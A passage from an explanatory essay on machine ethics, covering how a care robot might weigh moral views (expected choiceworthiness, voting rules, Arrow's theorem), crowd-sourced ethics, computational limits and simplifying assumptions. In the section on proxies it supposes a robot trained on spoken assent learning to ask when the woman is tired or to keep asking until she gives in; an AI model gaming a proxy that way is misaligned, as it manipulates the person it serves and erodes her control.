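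EC(*A*) = Σᵢ *p*(*Tᵢ*) × CWᵢ(*A*),

where *p*(*Tᵢ*) is the credence in view *i* and CWᵢ(*A*) is the score that *A* gets on that view. The decision-maker should choose the option with the highest total. The designer might score the refused call like this:

| View | Credence | Call now | Wait and ask again | Leave alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Welfare | 0.55 | 10 | 6 | 0 |
| Autonomy | 0.30 | 0 | 6 | 10 |
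| Relationship | 0.15 | 3 | 10 | 0 |
| **Expected choiceworthiness** | | **5.95** | **6.60** | **3.00** |

The total for calling, for example, is 0.55 × 10 + 0.30 × 0 + 0.15 × 3 = 5.95. Waiting has the highest total, although it ranks first only on the view the designer finds least likely. This is because it scores fairly well on every view, while each of the other options scores worst on at least one.

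The main argument for averaging is that we already do it when we are uncertain about facts. MacAskill and colleagues argue that a basic moral principle can have a 30% chance of being true, just as there can be a 30% chance that the woman has broken her hip, even though the principle is presumably true either in all circumstances or in none. They compare it to the thousandth digit of π. That digit could not have been different, but someone who has not worked it out should still be willing to pay up to ten cents for a bet that pays a dollar if it is a 7.

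They add that people often cannot tell which kind of uncertainty they have. The designer may doubt whether the woman's refusal counts without knowing whether the doubt is factual (how much the woman understands) or moral (how much anyone must understand before a refusal binds others). It would be odd if the designer had to settle that before knowing how to decide.

Kyle Bogosian proposed in 2017 to build this approach into machines. He thought that earlier projects had not dealt satisfactorily with the disagreement among moral philosophers, and that machines should be designed to be fundamentally uncertain about morality. The machine would have some credence in each of several theories and a procedure for combining them. A design team that includes both a utilitarian and a Kantian could then build the robot without first settling which of them is right. They would still have to agree on the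 credences, though, and the Kantian is unlikely to accept a very low credence in Kantianism.

### Comparing one theory's scores with another's

The scores are less familiar quantities than the credences. If the designer multiplies the autonomy view's scores by five, calling gets 0, waiting 30 and leaving her alone 50. The totals become 5.95 for calling, 13.80 for waiting and 15.00 for leaving her alone, so the robot leaves. The designer can produce any of the three answers by changing only this multiplier, without changing the credences. Calling wins if the multiplier is below about 0.64, waiting wins between there and 4, and leaving her alone wins above 4.

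Whether the multiplication is legitimate depends on what the scores mean. Often a moral view determines only how the gaps between options compare. On the autonomy view, waiting is six-tenths of the way from the worst option to the best, and the scores 0, 30 and 50 express this just as well as 0, 6 and 10. If CW represents a view of this kind, so does *k* × CW + *c* for any positive *k* and any *c*, much as Celsius and Fahrenheit describe the same temperatures. If this is all the scores mean, the designer has only changed units, and it is absurd for the robot to act differently.

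But someone who writes 50 may also mean that overriding a refusal is far more serious than anything at stake on the welfare view. If so, she disagrees with the designer who wrote 10, and the robot should act differently. The formula treats her 50 the same way whether or not she means this. Someone has to say how a unit of one view compares with a unit of another, and the views themselves may not settle it.

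Even moral theories that seem similar can be hard to compare. Utilitarianism, in the version relevant here, aims to maximise total wellbeing, while prioritarianism gives extra weight to the wellbeing of people who are worse off. Suppose two people aged 16 will die now unless they receive a drug that would give each of them nine more years. Both theories imply that saving both people is twice as good as saving one, so one might use the value of saving one as a common unit. If wellbeing is just years lived and the prioritarian values a life at the square root of its length, saving one person is worth 25 − 16 = 9 to the utilitarian and √25 − √16 = 1 to the prioritarian. One prioritarian unit then equals nine utilitarian ones. For people aged 64, however, the same nine years are still worth 9 to the utilitarian but only about 0.5 to the prioritarian, so one prioritarian unit equals almost twice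 as many utilitarian units as before. MacAskill and colleagues conclude that this common measure fails, though they believe that other comparisons between theories are often meaningful.

The designer made a choice of this kind when she filled in her table, before any multiplying. By giving each view's best option 10 and its worst option 0, she assumed that the views have equally much at stake in the refused call. The philosopher Ted Lockhart defended that convention as fair competition among moral theories, like giving each citizen one vote. Andrew Sepielli replied that it is arbitrary, and that fairness is the wrong standard for working out how theories actually compare, because a theory can't be treated unfairly the way a person can.

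The convention also has strange results when one applies it to all possible choices at once. MacAskill and colleagues imagine Sophie, who has 1% credence in a theory that absolutely forbids lying and 99% credence in a version of utilitarianism whose worst possible outcome is ten billion people living in agony. Equalising the two ranges makes a single lie as bad as that outcome. Sophie therefore must not lie to a murderer at her door to save her family, even though she is almost certain that she should.

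For theories that cannot be compared, MacAskill and colleagues prefer to equalise the spread of the scores rather than their range, a method they call variance voting. For each view, the designer subtracts the average score from each option's score and divides the result by the standard deviation, which measures how far the scores typically lie from their average. A view that scores all options equally cannot affect the decision, and the standard deviation measures how far a view is from such indifference. Equalising it therefore gives views with the same credence the same influence. With the designer's numbers, and weighting the three options equally, calling gets 0.19, waiting 0.34 and leaving her alone −0.53, so the robot waits. Multiplying the autonomy scores by five doesn't change this, because the division cancels the increase.

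Variance voting is a good answer if there is no fact about how the views compare. If there is one, and overriding a refusal really is five times as serious as the table suggests, variance voting ignores it. More fundamentally, *There is no such thing as expected moral choice worthiness (2023)* argues that on minimal definitions of a moral theory the average is undefined, and that any method for deciding under moral uncertainty must produce pathological results.

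### Counting ranks instead of scores

Some moral theories rank options without scoring them. Kant held that murder is worse than lying and that lying is worse than failing to help someone in need, but MacAskill and colleagues doubt that it makes sense to ask which of those gaps is larger on his view. They handle such theories by voting, treating each theory as a voter whose ballot counts in proportion to the credence in it.

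Their preferred rule is the Borda count. With three options, a view's top option gets 2 points, the next gets 1 and the last gets 0. The designer multiplies each view's points by the credence in that view and adds up the results for each option. Calling wins with 1.25, ahead of waiting with 1.15 and leaving her alone with 0.60. With the same three views and credences as before, a respectable method now has the robot do what her daughter wants.

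The designer should choose a method based on what she knows about each view, which is the position MacAskill and colleagues take. Calling wins under the Borda count because the count treats the steps between ranks as equal. On the welfare view, waiting scored 6 out of 10 but gets only half as many points as calling. On the relationship view, calling scored only 3 and also gets half. If the designer trusts her scores, she should not use the Borda count, because it discards information she has. If she made up the scores to fill in the table and trusts only the order, she cannot justify relying on the 6.60.

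Pivato's tutorial also covered approval voting, in which each voter marks every acceptable option and the option with the most marks wins. When the voters are moral theories, the result depends on what counts as acceptable. If each view approves only its best option, calling wins with 0.55. If each view approves every option that scores at least 5, waiting wins with 1.00 because all three views approve it, while calling still has 0.55. A designer could therefore choose the threshold to get a particular result.

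The Borda count is similarly sensitive to how the options are listed. MacAskill and colleagues give the example of a runaway train that will kill five people. Sophie can do nothing, flick a switch that diverts the train so that it kills one person, or push a large man onto the track to stop it. She has 40% credence in utilitarianism and 30% in each of two Kantian theories, and flicking the switch scores highest. Then she learns that she can flick the switch to the left or to the right, with the same effect. If these count as two options, doing nothing scores highest. The remedy is to give every option a size, so that the two ways of flicking the switch share the weight that one had before. That works, but someone has to assign the sizes. If a robot can phone a daughter, a nurse or an ambulance, for example, someone must decide how much weight each call gets.

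A care robot will also face repeated refusals, and each evening's decision could look defensible even if the year as a whole looks bad to everyone. In *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory*, Gustafsson argues that following one's favourite theory can lead to a sequence of choices that has lower expected moral value than the opposite choices on every theory one finds at all likely. He argues the same of the Borda count and of methods that equalise variance.

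A newer approach lets the machine choose the method. *MET (2026)*, a project on moral reasoning across languages and cultures, prompts a language model with a situation and a list of criteria to select from, five of which concern moral uncertainty. The model can commit to the most defensible framework, compare several frameworks without a common metric, judge how credible the competing theories are and choose the most probable answer, maximise expected value, or choose whatever leads to the least harmful outcome. In the designer's example, the most probable answer is to call, but maximising expected value leads to waiting. Caution about the worst case also leads to waiting, which never scores below 6. A model that selects the method may therefore also select the action, and the woman's daughter would need to see the method to know why the robot acted as it did.

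### Arrow's theorem

So far the voters have been one designer's theories. Voting among real people raises a further difficulty, which the Marquis de Condorcet described in 1785. Suppose the mother, the nurse and the daughter vote on what the robot should do. The mother ranks leaving her alone first, then waiting, then calling. The nurse ranks waiting first, then calling, then leaving her alone. The daughter ranks calling first, then leaving her mother alone, then waiting, because she doesn't want the robot to pester her mother with questions. Two of the three prefer leaving her alone to waiting, two prefer waiting to calling, and two prefer calling to leaving her alone, so whatever the robot does, a majority would prefer another option.

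Kenneth Arrow proved that the trouble goes beyond majority voting. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) sets out his framework. There is a fixed set of options and a finite number of people, each of whom ranks all the options from better to worse, perhaps with ties. A procedure takes everyone's rankings and returns a collective result. Arrow asked which procedures meet these conditions:

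1. *Unrestricted domain*: the procedure works for every possible combination of individual rankings.
2. *Social ordering*: the result is always a ranking, perhaps with ties, and never a cycle.
3. *Weak Pareto*: if everyone strictly prefers *x* to *y*, the result ranks *x* above *y*.
4. *Non-dictatorship*: there is no one person whose strict preferences the result always follows.
5. *Independence of irrelevant alternatives*: how the result ranks *x* against *y* depends only on how each person ranks *x* against *y*.

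The theorem is that if there are at least three options, no procedure meets all five.

It applies to the Borda count, which takes only rankings as input and fails the fifth condition. In the designer's example, if waiting were slightly better than leaving the woman alone on the autonomy view, instead of slightly worse, the order of calling and waiting would stay the same on every view. But waiting would get 2 points on the autonomy view instead of 1, which would raise its total from 1.15 to 1.45 and put it ahead of calling. The choice between calling and waiting therefore depends on the position of a third option, leaving her alone, which does not win in either case.

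Following a favourite theory meets every condition except non-dictatorship. So would a weighted majority vote on each pair of options here, since a view with 0.55 of the votes wins every time. (MacAskill and colleagues reject the more refined pairwise methods for another reason. With these methods, becoming more confident in a theory can lead to a choice that is worse by that theory's own standards.)

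Arrow's theorem does not apply to maximising expected choiceworthiness, which takes scores on a common scale as input. Arrow allowed only rankings because he thought it made no sense to add one person's utility to another's. Anyone who uses the formula has to reject the corresponding doubt about moral theories, so they avoid the theorem only by taking on the comparison problem. The theorem does not apply to approval voting either if the approvals are grades that people give directly, but then everyone must mean roughly the same by "acceptable". Variance voting also takes more than rankings as input, but MacAskill and colleagues admit that it has a related fault, because removing a losing option can change which of the others wins.

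The theorem should worry the designer more if the voters are people than if they are moral theories. Making one person the dictator may wrong the others, unless the decision was that person's to make. Nobody is wronged when a single theory decides the outcome, and the designer would want this if that theory were clearly right.

### Asking experts, asking everyone

Someone has to supply the credences and scores for any formula. The Andersons would ask ethicists and act only where they agree. Ethicists know the arguments and counterexamples, which gives them an advantage over an engineer but doesn't make their intuitions reliable. Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman reported in 2012 that the order in which professional philosophers read moral dilemmas affected their judgements about as much as it affected other people's. It is also unclear which experts to ask. Neither a geriatrician, who knows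 what an hour on a cold floor does to an 80-year-old, nor an ethicist, who knows the literature on refusal, has met this woman.

The best-known attempt to ask everyone for their moral views is the Moral Machine, a website on which visitors decided what a driverless car should do in a crash it could not avoid. In each dilemma, the car could stay on course and kill one group or swerve and kill another. The groups differed in such things as size, age, sex and whether they were people or pets. Edmond Awad and colleagues published the results in *Nature* in 2018, based on about 40 million decisions from 233 countries and territories. Overall, people preferred to spare humans over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. The preference for the young was much weaker in a group of countries that included many in East Asia and stronger in one that included much of Latin America,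 so a car that followed the world average would not match the preferences of either group.

The same year, *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, by Ritesh Noothigattu, Awad and others, used the answers from 1.3 million people to model each person's preferences, then combined these models into one for the whole group. For a new dilemma, the system estimated how the group would vote and chose accordingly. Delphi later also relied on crowd judgments, applying them to everyday situations without explicit voting.

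Researchers still use the data. *Where Should Society Draw the Line? (2026)* treats 137 countries as voters in its experiments. For each country *i* it fits a list *uⁱ* of 24 weights, one for each morally relevant feature, to the choices that people there made. If *f_a* and *f_b* list the features of two outcomes, the country chooses *a* when

*uⁱ* · (*f_a* − *f_b*) > 0,

that is, when the weighted differences between the outcomes add up to more than zero. The experiment generates 10,000 random dilemmas and lets the countries vote on them. This is convenient for testing voting rules. As a record of what people think, it is thinner, since disagreement inside a country vanishes before the vote begins. A country's model also had to match at least half of the choices used to fit it, which a coin would manage on average.

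The Moral Machine is now mostly of historical interest as a guide to how cars should behave. Its participants were self-selected, they judged cartoons of crashes whose outcomes were known in advance, and they gave no reasons. A car programmed to follow their judgements would also keep following them after public opinion had changed. The project's lasting contribution was to show that moral judgements differ measurably by region, which makes it harder for a company in California to assume that everyone shares its staff's intuitions.

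Experts and the public are better at answering different questions. A designer who wants to know whether a moral view survives objections should ask ethicists, who spend their time raising them. Baum and Slavkovik note that everyday morality mixes in decency, custom and safety, and that it often fails to withstand rigorous ethical analysis. But an ethicist's opinion is little help in predicting whether people will accept a robot that acts on the view. The public's answer is evidence about acceptance, and perhaps some evidence about what is right. Scallan wondered whether aggregating our existing moral views might bring us closer to moral truth, as averaging many guesses can improve an estimate, but reports that Pivato was not sympathetic to the idea. The earlier objection to Delphi also applies here, because nobody has an independent way to check the crowd's answer.

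*Computer Says I Don't Know (2021)* uses survey data to describe the moral differences in a society as a small number of classes of people with distinct moral preferences, and bases an AI system's moral uncertainty on these classes. If 30% of people belong to a class that cares most about autonomy, the machine can treat this roughly as a credence of 0.30. But a credence is a judgement about how likely a view is to be right, whereas the 30% only measures how many people hold the view, however good their arguments are. Designers who substitute one for the other represent moral disagreement as moral uncertainty without resolving either.

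### Who gets a say

Baum and Slavkovik conclude more generally that designers still make moral choices when they combine people's opinions. They decide who counts as a stakeholder, how to measure what stakeholders think and which rule combines the results. The moral problem shifts to these decisions, where fewer people look for it.

The same problem arises in training today's language models. *Social Choice for AI Alignment* (Conitzer, 2024) points out that developers may train a model on people's preferences between its answers or on a list of high-level principles. Either way, someone decides whose preferences or principles to use and how to weigh them when they conflict. *Who decides what AI values*, a University of Toronto announcement of a talk by Kate Larson, warns that current methods typically average the feedback into one model for everybody, which can silence minorities. It presents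 pluralistic alignment, which uses explicit procedures to combine or accommodate different values, as an alternative. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026) also applies social choice theory, the study of collective decisions, to the control of AI.

Defenders of formulas have a good reply to these worries, which is that every robot that responds to a refusal weighs the views somehow. If the designer writes no table, the weighing happens in a meeting, in a training set or in a programmer's head, where nobody outside can find it. With a table, the daughter can point to the 0 for calling under the autonomy view and say that it is wrong. Baum and Slavkovik think that without agreement on principles, we can at best aim for a procedure that states its assumptions, lets others examine them and stays open to revision. A formula can do this well if its makers publish the inputs and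 show how the answer changes when they vary. A table that shows only "wait: 6.60" gives a false impression of precision. The designer should also publish that multiplying the autonomy scores by anything above 4 changes the answer to leaving her alone.

The reply does not establish that every view should be included in the sum. Amartya Sen proposed in 1970 that some matters should be up to particular individuals, whatever everyone else prefers. He called this condition liberalism and proved that it can conflict with other attractive conditions on collective choice, including respect for unanimous preferences. Baum and Slavkovik think the condition remains important for machines that act for one person, such as household robots. If someone considers nudity wrong and wants her phone to block nude pictures, polling a million strangers about it would violate her autonomy.

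The refused call looks like such a case, at least while the woman is capable of deciding. Her own answer should then set the rule, rather than count as one vote among three or as part of the 30% who favour autonomy. The designer can ask her in advance what the robot should do if she refuses help and her chosen contact does not answer, and her daughter can argue with her about her answer. The designer's credences matter only for what the woman did not foresee or can no longer decide, such as a refusal after a blow to the head.

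Even there, the table may leave out an option. Pivato ended his tutorial with the open question of how a moral agent should revise her beliefs when the outcomes, the moral theories and her own awareness of the possibilities can all change. The designer thought of three views and three options. The woman might suggest a fourth option, that the robot ring her neighbour, who has a key and makes no fuss. No way of weighing the original numbers would have produced that answer, because the option was not in the table.

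## Simplifying the situation for a machine

The designer left the neighbour with the key out of her table because she had never heard of this person. However many questions she asks, something will always be missing. Suppose the robot describes the scene with twenty yes-or-no facts, such as whether the woman has fallen, whether she is answering, whether she is bleeding and whether the kitchen is on fire. These facts can combine in 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, ways. A committee that spent one minute deciding each case would need nearly nine years of eight-hour working days. Suppose also that the robot has five possible actions (wait, ask again, ring the chosen contact, ring the neighbour, call emergency support) and picks one at each of six moments. That makes 5⁶, or 15,625, plans, and about 16 billion pairings of a situation with a plan.

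A computer could get through 16 billion pairings quickly enough, but someone must first tell it what makes one pairing better than another. Rules make this manageable because each covers many situations. "If the kitchen is on fire, call the fire brigade" covers all 524,288 situations in which there is a fire, because it leaves out the other nineteen facts. Every usable rule leaves out most of the facts, so the designer has to decide which ones the robot can safely ignore.

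### How hard ethical problems are to compute

Stenseke (2023), in *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics*, asks which moral problems a computer could solve in a reasonable time. He starts with a salad bar, where sun-dried tomatoes and pineapple may each be delicious but are horrible together, so you can't find the best salad by scoring the ingredients one at a time. Actions combine in the same way. Ringing the daughter and calling an ambulance may each be a good idea, but if the robot does both, the daughter may race across town to an empty house. To find the best result, a planner has to score whole combinations of actions, and *n* actions give 2ⁿ − 1 combinations.

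The order of actions matters too. Promising the woman not to call anyone and then calling is a betrayal, whereas calling and then promising not to call anyone else is not. Four actions give 15 combinations if order is ignored and 64 if it counts. For ten actions, the numbers are 1,023 and 9,864,100.

Computer scientists usually call a problem tractable if the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the input *n*, such as *n*² or *n*³. Exponential growth such as 2ⁿ eventually defeats any computer. At a billion combinations a second, 50 actions would take 13 days and 60 would take about 37 years. (Stenseke's figure of 37 billion years is a slip.) His survey places ethical problems in the standard classes of difficulty, of which these are the most important here:

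| Class | What it means | A problem in the class |
|---|---|---|
| P | A computer can solve it in a number of steps that grows as a fixed power of *n* | Picking the best single action when all outcomes are known |
| NP-complete | A computer can check a proposed solution quickly, but nobody knows a quick way to find one | Deciding whether a set of "and", "or" and "not" statements can all be true |
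| PSPACE-complete | Among the hardest problems that need only a moderate amount of memory, though perhaps an enormous amount of time | Deciding whether a formula of temporal logic, the logic of "always" and "eventually", is true in every model |
| EXPTIME-complete | The number of steps must grow exponentially in the worst case | Deciding whether a formula about what programs bring about can be true |
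| Undecidable | No program gives the right answer in every case | Finding the best policy over an unlimited future when the machine cannot observe everything |

Nobody has proved that NP-complete problems lack a quick solution, but almost all computer scientists believe it, and Stenseke assumes it.

Uncertainty makes the computation harder. A robot that hears a thud, a silence and a cough might use a Bayesian network, a diagram showing how events affect each other's probabilities, to work out how likely it is that the woman has hit her head. Calculating such probabilities, or even approximating them, is in general NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly. The calculation is quick if each event depends only on the one before it, but the designer is then assuming that the causes of a fall form a chain, and they may not.

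How hard it is to compute with a moral logic depends largely on the question. In basic modal logic, the family to which the possible-worlds treatment of obligation belongs, a computer can check whether a formula is true in one given model in time proportional to the size of the problem. Checking whether the formula is true in every model is PSPACE-complete in most versions of the logic. Stenseke also describes a tractable deontic logic that can handle exceptions, but it is fast partly because it allows only very simple statements inside its obligations.

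A designer can exploit this by asking whether a plan is acceptable instead of searching for the best one. *Towards Contrastive Explanations for Comparing the Ethics of Plans* (2020) describes an approach of this kind, in which a formula expresses a moral principle and a program evaluates it on a given plan. For example, the principle that no action in a plan may be bad in itself becomes

⋀ ¬Bad(*a*), for every action *a* in the plan,

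where ⋀ joins all the statements with "and". This needs only one check per action. If a plan involves lying to the woman, it fails, and Bad(lying) is the explanation. The designer gives up any assurance that no better plan exists.

Stenseke concludes that perfect moral machines are impossible. This is right if a perfect machine must find the exact best answer to any moral problem. But the results mostly describe the worst case, and Stenseke grants that they pose no problem for small inputs and may have little bearing on many real systems. A computer can list the care robot's 15,625 plans in well under a second. The main reasons to simplify in the kitchen are that the robot has too little information about what has happened and that nobody has time to say what every plan would be worth, rather than a lack of computing power. The complexity results matter more to a designer who wants the robot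 to weigh all the consequences of a call for years ahead, because she will have to limit how far ahead it looks.

### An argument from the halting problem

*Why Machines Can't Be Moral* (Passamonti, 2024) directs a more sweeping argument at machines that learn their moral principles from data. The argument relies on a theorem that Alan Turing proved in 1936 and runs roughly as follows.

1. A moral agent must be able to reach a decision in every situation.
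2. A machine that has learned its principles from data is a program whose workings nobody can read.
3. No program can work out, for every program and every input, whether that program will eventually stop. This is the halting problem.
4. So no "Moral Checking Machine" could guarantee that the learned machine will always reach a decision, and the machine is not a moral agent.

Passamonti illustrates this with a military drone on its way to destroy enemy aircraft. Civilians gather near the target, perhaps as human shields, and the drone's software has to reassess the strike. If its calculation never ends, the drone will carry out the strike because that was its last instruction. Passamonti says a human operator would always decide, even if the decision was to continue.

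The argument fails between steps 3 and 4. Turing's theorem rules out a single checker that works for all programs, but it is still possible, and often easy, to prove that a particular program always stops. For example, a program that counts down from ten and then picks an action will stop. A designer can use only programs that she has proved will stop. The drone in the story is dangerous because somebody set it to carry on with the strike by default. A designer can instead add a timer that makes the drone abort the strike if the software has not decided within a tenth of a second.

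It is relatively easy to guarantee that a learned system will stop. An ordinary neural network does a fixed number of calculations for each output, even if those calculations are hard to interpret. A language model could in principle go on writing forever, but developers cap the length of its answers. By contrast, a rule-based program that searches for proofs in first-order logic, the logic of "all" and "some", may never finish if no proof exists. Passamonti suggests that rule-based machines may be more predictable, and they may be in other ways, but not in whether they will stop.

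The comparison with people is also unfair. Passamonti counts an operator who carries on as having made a decision, but a drone that carries on as having failed to make one. People sometimes freeze or dither until it is too late to choose, and we still consider them moral agents. If human reasoning is a kind of computation, Turing's theorem applies to it as well. If it isn't, Passamonti still needs a reason to think it always reaches an answer.

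The argument does draw attention to what a machine does when it runs out of time. The care robot's designer should decide this in advance rather than leave it to depend on whatever the program was doing last. For example, the robot could call the chosen contact if it is still calculating after a few seconds.

### How many people, how far ahead

With limited time, the robot cannot consider everyone who might be affected and also follow the consequences far into the future. Kanwal, Tran and Mineault (2026), in *Bounded Morality*, turn this into a formal trade-off. The breadth *b* of a model is the number of people or groups it represents plus the number of links between them. Its depth *H* is how many steps ahead it looks. They suggest a simple formula for the cost of using it:

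α*b* + β*bHᵖ* ≤ *B*,

where *B* is the available computing budget, α and β are fixed costs, and *p* is at least 1. If *p* is 1 and looking ahead accounts for most of the cost, doubling the breadth halves the depth. The formula is a convenient assumption and does not come from measurements.

A poor choice of breadth or depth leads to regret, which is the value of the best possible action minus the value of the one chosen, judging both by their full consequences. Kanwal and colleagues work through an example with an online network of two extremists, two moderates and one person who connects them. A moderator can sanction only the extremists, or the connector as well. Sanctions reduce polarisation at once but cause resentment, which spreads. The model gives these scores, where higher (less negative) is better:

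| Steps considered | Sanction extremists only | Sanction connector too |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | −0.297 | −0.088 |
| 10 | −0.581 | −0.715 |
| No limit | −0.634 | −0.955 |

Looking two steps ahead, the moderator sanctions the connector, because this quickly stops polarisation from reaching the moderates. Resentment at the sanction comes later and spreads through all the connector's links. Over a longer horizon, sanctioning only the extremists is better by about 0.32.

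Too little breadth does the same damage. If the model treats the extremists and the connector as one group, sanctioning only the extremists is no longer an option, however far ahead the model looks. Merging only the two extremists does no harm here. A model can therefore be much simpler than the world without leading to a worse decision, as long as it separates people who need different treatment. Because all the numbers in the example were chosen rather than measured, it shows that such reversals can happen but not how often they do.

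People who share values may disagree for the same reason. Suppose the daughter and the visiting nurse both want whatever is best for the woman over the next year. The daughter thinks about tonight and wants the robot to call. The nurse wants the robot to wait, because she expects the woman to unplug it for good after a second unwanted call. They might settle this by looking at the same longer forecast.

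If they still disagreed after that, the cause would probably be a difference in values, which *Bounded Morality* is less able to address. It assumes that there is a true measure of welfare and that the decision-maker knows it. The woman may want to be left alone for its own sake, and looking further ahead won't change her mind. Kanwal and colleagues also treat moral theories as strategies for saving effort, so that a duty not to lie is useful because it leaves fewer options to examine. They admit that this is a caricature. A Kantian thinks lying is wrong even when examining the option would take no effort.

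### Measuring something else instead

The robot cannot measure autonomy, so the designer has it listen for a spoken "yes" or "no". Spoken assent is a proxy, something a machine can measure in place of a value it cannot.

This proxy goes wrong in both directions. The woman may say "no" because she is concussed, or because she says no to everything the robot suggests. She may say "yes" to a call because her daughter is standing over her. She may also nod or say "I suppose so", and someone has to decide how the robot should interpret that. A person in the room would also consider her tone, whether she is looking at the phone, and what she said the last time this happened.

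A proxy usually becomes less reliable once a machine is trained to produce it. Suppose the manufacturer trains the robot to obtain assent before it acts, counting each "yes" as a success. The robot may learn to ask when she is tired, or to keep asking until she gives in. She would agree more often but have less and less control over what happens in her home. It is safer to make assent a condition for acting but never a training target. Even then, someone should occasionally ask her, without the robot involved, whether it does what she wants.

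### A fixed list of features

Munir, Rodoshi and colleagues (2026), in *Are You the A-hole?*, built a system that reduces everyday disputes to four yes-or-no features. They took 600 of the most divisive posts from the Reddit forum about personal quarrels that was the source of many of Delphi's situations. OpenAI's language model GPT-5.1 read the comments on each post and recorded whether, according to each comment, the poster had caused harm, intended it, shown empathy and apologised. It also rated each comment from 1 to 5 on strength of justification, deliberation, use of ethical principles, fairness and freedom from bias.

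The ratings determine how much each comment counts. On harm and intent, its weight is

(justification + deliberation) × freedom from bias,

which can be at most 50. On empathy and apology, ethical principles and fairness replace the two terms in the brackets. A logic solver called Z3 then finds the set of four answers that contradicts the least total weight, and a fixed series of rules turns these into a verdict:

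- If there was no harm, the poster was not in the wrong.
- If the harm was intended, the poster was in the wrong.
- If the harm was accidental and the poster showed empathy or apologised, nobody was in the wrong.
- If the harm was accidental and the poster did neither, everyone was in the wrong.

The system changed Reddit's verdict on 372 of the 600 posts, or 62%, most often from "not in the wrong" to "in the wrong". Munir and colleagues had three reviewers check 50 posts without seeing Reddit's verdict or the solver's four answers. The reviewers agreed with the system 86% of the time. People who checked the language model's readings of 400 comments accepted 81% of them.

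The 62% is less impressive than it sounds. Reddit's verdict is the label on the highest-scoring comment, and the researchers deliberately picked posts that divided the commenters. Almost any other method would therefore have changed many verdicts. The agreement with reviewers is better evidence, but the reviewers were few and fairly similar, and each post got only one review.

The solver also does less than the word "logic" suggests. The researchers gave it no rules connecting the four features, so it can settle each one separately by adding up the weights on either side, which a spreadsheet could do. One expert of weight 50 would tie with ten trolls of weight 5 each, but the researchers say the solver would side with the expert, and they use this example to show that good reasoning counts for more than the number of people on a side.

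Settling the features separately can produce a verdict that most commenters reject. Suppose three commenters have equal weight. The first says the poster did harm on purpose, the second says the poster did harm by accident and apologised, and the third says the poster acted on purpose but harmed nobody. Two of the three see harm and two see intent, so the system finds the poster in the wrong, although only the first commenter thinks so.

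Munir and colleagues acknowledge that their list leaves out power, the history between the people, consent and proportionality, which are often what a quarrel is about. A woman who turns away a brother who has stolen from her for years hurts him on purpose, but the rules cannot take the theft into account. The system also never examines the other person's conduct. It bases the verdict that everyone was in the wrong on the poster's failure to make amends, a proxy that does not show whether the other person was also to blame.

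Under these rules, the care robot would be in the wrong whenever it knowingly upset the woman by calling for help, however badly hurt she was, because no feature records whether the call was proportionate. The designer could add the four missing features, but that would raise the number of combinations from 16 to 256, and someone would have to define "consent" as a yes-or-no fact. The designer might do better to start from the disputed cases and add only the features that change the answer.

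### Outcomes known in advance

The runaway train from the previous section is a version of the trolley problem, in which we know exactly who will die on each track. *Away from Trolley Problems and Toward Risk Management* (2020) lists the usual complaints about applying the problem to automated vehicles: it offers a false choice between two options, fixes the outcomes in advance, assumes perfect knowledge of the surroundings and is unrealistic. The article also defends the simplification as a way to start a discussion. If we remove all uncertainty, any disagreement about whether to divert the train must be about something else, such as whether killing is worse than letting die. The Moral Machine survey simplified crashes in the same way.

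When the philosopher Johannes Himmelreich worked with automotive engineers at Stanford, he expected to discuss choices between the lives of passengers and pedestrians. Instead, as he writes in *The everyday ethical challenges of self-driving cars* (The Conversation), the lab meetings were about how a car should approach a pedestrian crossing, a question he had thought was easy.

Deciding when a car should slow down is hard because nobody knows whether anyone is about to cross. Suppose a parked van hides the kerb. Slowing down adds five seconds to the trip, and a car that does not slow down will hit someone once in every 200,000 approaches. Slowing down every time then adds about 278 hours of travelling time for each collision avoided, which most people would gladly accept. If the risk is one in 200 million, it adds about 32 years. Somewhere between these figures, reasonable people will begin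 to disagree, and because many cars run identical code, one choice of setting applies to all of them.

A rule such as "never kill an innocent person" gives a clear answer when the outcomes are certain. At the crossing, any normal speed carries some chance of killing someone, so the rule either forbids driving or needs a threshold of acceptable risk. The trolley problem doesn't help in choosing that threshold, and it leaves out the question of who should choose it. Himmelreich thinks the crossing raises questions about what kind of traffic system people want, and that a city or a society has to agree on the answers. *Principles and Reasons Behind Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios* (2025) uses a similar case, a crossing with limited visibility, as an example of a routine conflict between safety, the law and the flow of traffic.

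The care robot's norm, "Respect her refusal unless her life is in danger", has the same gap. Every fall at 80 puts her life in some danger, so the designer has to say how much is enough, and the robot has to estimate the danger from a camera image and a few words. If the designer writes the norm as though the robot will know how much danger she is in, the designer is treating the fall like a trolley problem, where the facts are given.

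### Where the model stops

Engineers make large systems manageable by abstraction, treating a part as a box with inputs and outputs and ignoring the rest. In *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems* (2019), Andrew Selbst and colleagues argued that research on fair algorithms often draws the box too tightly, a mistake they called the framing trap. A program that scores defendants' risk of reoffending might be fair by some mathematical measure, but judges decide what to do with the scores. If they follow the program's advice for some defendants and overrule it for others, the decisions can be unfair even though the scores are fair.

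They described four more traps, all of which could apply to the care robot. Rules that suited the first users may not suit people in another town, who may have different ideas about when family should step in (the portability trap). A formula for respecting the woman's wishes may leave out that she wants to be able to argue about them (the formalism trap). Her daughter may visit less often because the robot is there, which would make a fall more dangerous than when the designer studied the household (the ripple effect trap). Finally, a handrail by the sink might have helped her more than any robot (the solutionism trap).

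These mistakes are hard to catch because everything in the model can be correct. The robot may detect the fall, register the refusal and ring the right number exactly as its rules require, but the woman will still be on the floor if the person who answers lives two hours away and has no key.

### Keeping a record of assumptions

Defenders of formal methods can fairly reply that everyone simplifies. A carer who comes into the kitchen does not consider twenty facts and 15,625 plans either. She notices a few things and acts, and she may be unable to say afterwards what she ignored. A formal model, like the designer's table of scores, at least has its assumptions written down where others can challenge them. Because Munir and colleagues published their four features and said what was missing, we can object that they leave out consent. It would be much harder to list what Delphi had failed to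 learn.

This is a good defence as far as it goes, but a list of features shows only what someone thought to include. In the social network example, nothing in the model that merges the connector with the extremists would warn the moderator that the best option has disappeared. The designer therefore needs to write down what each simplification assumes and describe a case in which the assumption would be false. For the care robot, part of the record might look like this:

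| Assumption | A case that would break it | How anyone would notice |
|---|---|---|
| A spoken "no" is her own considered decision | She has hit her head and thinks it is 1985 | Her answers do not fit the questions |
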